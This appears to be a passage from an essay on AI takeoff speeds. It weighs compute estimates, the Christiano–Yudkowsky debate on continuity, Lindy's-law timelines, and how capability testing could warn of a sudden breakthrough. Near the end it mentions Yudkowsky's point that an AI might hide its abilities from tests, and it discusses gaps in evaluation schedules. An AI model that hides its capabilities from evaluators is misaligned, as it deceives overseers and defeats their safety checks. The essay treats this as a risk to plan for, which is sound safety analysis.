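Even AlphaZero needed a lot of compute to cross the human range. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised its skill by 2 to 4 human standard deviations, so going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take 2.1 to 3.5 years. For the first AIs that match top human experts more generally, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same gain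 of 5.5 standard deviations would then take about 38,000 times the compute, or 6.6 years at that growth rate.

### Would a large cluster get there first?

Those waits become much shorter if Byrnes is right about compute. Multiplying 2 × 10²² operations by 38,000 gives about 8 × 10²⁶, roughly 40 times the amount used to train GPT-4. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since 2022, they passed that level in about 2025. A company with a working method could therefore cover the whole range in one run, with chips it already owns.

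Greenblatt expects the first working version to be far less efficient than that, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, so it would first appear on a very large cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, he expects someone with far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He gives only about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the basement scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI.

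Recent language models offer some support for the view that compute matters even when algorithms improve. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million GPU-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale. If the key ideas of a new paradigm also work best at large scale, a small team could have the right idea and see little sign of it in its results, and anyone watching its experiments would miss it too.

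Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress. That caution seems right for a new paradigm, since it could gain more or less from scale than the transformer did.

If the first version does run on a large cluster, outsiders would have some time before it could be copied with far less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Its guess for the next year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. If the compute needed for a new paradigm fell 20-fold every year, it would drop from 10²⁶ operations to Byrnes's 2 × 10²² in about 2.8 years. The same drop would take about 1.6 years at a factor of 200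 and 12 years at a factor of 2. Governments might have time to react to the first version, but they couldn't count on it.

### One discovery or twenty?

The third premise is that few hard discoveries remain once the method works at all. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain might depend on roughly 20 separate innovations. Evolution only makes small changes and keeps those that help, so each innovation must have been useful by itself. Researchers who found half of them might therefore have an AI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and they would still need years to find the rest.

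Another commenter pointed out that people don't have to find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he claims it will not look impressive next to language models until it is almost finished.

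Greenblatt offers language models as a counterexample. Their core idea would fit in a 30-page guide, but turning it into today's models took many years of research. Byrnes draws a different conclusion from that history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He found that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the transformer and a correction to how developers balanced model size and data, had probably increased training efficiency by less than a factor of 10. This suggests to him that researchers who have the right basic method soon get close to the best they can do with it.

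One of Byrnes's checks was nanochat, a small modern program that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the training cost. He suggests that the reduction could be roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the hardware more efficiently and 8× from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

The analysis is persuasive about the core algorithm, but it sets aside much of what made language models capable. Byrnes counts better data, longer context and RL separately, and all of these took years of work. He replies that brain-like AI wouldn't depend on large datasets and would need so little compute that researchers could test new ideas very quickly. He added a similar note to the original post in July 2026. This reply works only if his premises about data and compute are right, so we can't settle the question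 from the history of language models alone.

Greenblatt thinks AI progress will more likely stay fairly continuous, but he puts about a 10% chance on a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% on one at any point before very advanced superintelligence. He equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. A risk of that size is worth taking seriously when planning for the future of AI.

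### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

This disagreement predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that AI would transform the world gradually before superintelligence arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects a sudden change, went through the essay point by point in a published discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

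Christiano's test for gradual progress is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. He expects gradual progress mainly because a slightly worse version of any technology usually comes first. If someone can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, six months earlier it would have been worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the economy.

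Yudkowsky accepts that precursors come first but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next. If k is 0.999, the number of neutrons falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, and if k is 1.001, it rises by about the same factor. A reactor almost identical to a powerful one can therefore produce almost no power. Yudkowsky also argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world.

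Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution wasn't trying to produce animals that could build reactors. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so he argues that if general intelligence is useful, they will reach a weak form of it early and improve it. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that a small change to a brain can produce abilities in many new fields at once.

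In the reactor example, someone who could measure k while the reactor was being built up would see it approaching 1 and could predict the change well in advance, while someone watching only the power output would be surprised. Whether a sudden effect comes with warning therefore depends on whether anyone has identified the underlying quantity and can measure it.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, accepts that AlphaGo's rating might have risen smoothly on a chart inside DeepMind while the rise looked sudden to everyone else. But the commenter thinks this makes Christiano's view less useful, because people can nearly always find some smooth measure after the event. A forecaster has to choose the measure beforehand.

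The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Greenblatt treats the heavy investment in AI as roughly 2-to-1 evidence for the gradual view, because that view predicted it and the sudden view did not. Applied to a starting probability of one third, this lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to one fifth. But most of that money went into language models, so it is weaker evidence about a paradigm that might not need much money.

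Gradual progress doesn't guarantee much time either. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman less than a year later. A government that began to prepare at the 20% mark would have less time than many large laws take to draft, pass and enforce.

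### Later as well as sooner

Without a law, the new paradigm could also arrive much later than people expect. Alexander uses a crude substitute for a law in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Lindy's law is a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If A years have passed since the last comparable breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

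P = A / (A + t)

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning. He gives the medians and the earlier dates in the table, and the formula supplies the later ones:

| Breakthrough as important as | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

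In the opening example, a forecaster who was unsure of the threshold by a factor of ten either way had a range of about three years, while the middle half of this rule's possible dates for a new transformer spans 24 years. The rule uses no information about AI except the date of the last breakthrough. Alexander thinks its dates are probably too late, because the number of researchers has grown quickly and AI can increasingly help them. But Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion was thirty years too early, so optimism about an unmeasured method can be badly wrong.

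A range this wide is hard to plan for. Preparations that assume a breakthrough in three years may look foolish after ten, and people may drop them just before they are needed. But a 25% chance within three to five years is too large to ignore, which is Alexander's main point. AI could need a new paradigm and still become dangerous soon, though people who think it needs one often conclude that any danger is far away.

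Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue the old trend. While language models keep improving with scale, large developers have little reason to risk money on an alternative. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will resume where it left off, at about the same rate. Computer chess ratings kept rising at about the same rate for decades while programmers changed their methods.

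This is plausible for a change of method inside the large companies, but less so for an idea that needs little compute, which a small group could pursue while language models were still improving. Alexander's argument also gives a reason to expect a faster start. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up. Companies have already built the data centres, so next time they could skip most of this stage, which is when researchers had time to fit scaling laws.

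### Predictable returns attract money

A scaling law can make the ability it predicts arrive sooner. Investors are more willing to pay for a very large training run if the developer can forecast what it will achieve, and their money makes compute grow faster. Suppose that confidence in the law raises the growth of compute from threefold to fivefold a year. An ability that needs 100 times today's compute then arrives in 2.9 years instead of 4.2, so people have a forecast but 1.3 fewer years to act on it.

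Whether this is a good trade depends on what governments and companies would have done with the time. An extra 1.3 years is worth little if nobody knows the ability is coming, whereas 2.9 years of notice could be enough to develop tests and safeguards. But if they ignore the forecast, the only effect of the scaling law is that the danger arrives sooner.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers also invest when their products sell and when they fear falling behind competitors, and these motives are hard to separate from confidence in a scaling law. Alexander's argument suggests that a rival method with no measured scaling law would probably get less money and develop more slowly, since large developers prefer the method that still turns scale into results. Yudkowsky describes how this could change abruptly, when one exciting result persuades a company's board to put $100 million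 into scaling up. The lack of a law would then have delayed the investment and made the eventual jump in compute larger.

### Signs that would remain

Early, weak systems would be the most natural warning. If Greenblatt is right, a new paradigm would first appear as something expensive and unreliable, perhaps attached to a language model. Observers could look for methods that learn from far less data, or that do well on tasks where language models fail, but it would be hard to tell which of these methods matter. Byrnes compares the future paradigm, shortly before superintelligence, to probabilistic programming today, which has the best results on a few benchmarks and some enthusiastic supporters but which most researchers ignore. Many fields fit that description, and nearly all of them will stay small. Developers may also keep the system private, as DeepMind did when it waited more than three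 months to announce that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player.

Repeated testing can reveal an ability soon after it appears, without anyone having to predict when it will. Testers need to choose the interval between tests carefully if a system could cross a threshold within one training run. If tests happen only after each fourfold increase in effective compute, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, a 90-day run could go untested from day 23 until it ends. Weekly tests would be much better but could still be too infrequent, since AlphaGo Zero went from strong human play to superhuman play in about 25 hours.

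Test results also stay accurate only if a system's abilities remain roughly fixed after training. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning, so it might fail a test and work out the answer a month later. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that understood its situation well enough might hide what it could do. Tests can also only cover abilities that someone has thought to test for.

Observers can also track the inputs to research, such as the number of people working on alternatives to language models, their funding and the price of compute. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime (very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations) cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Observers can use that trend to judge how many more groups will be able to afford ambitious experiments, but not whether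 any of them has the right idea. If the last stretch really takes only 30 person-years, ten people could complete it in three years, and their spending on salaries and chips would be too small to show up in statistics about the AI industry.
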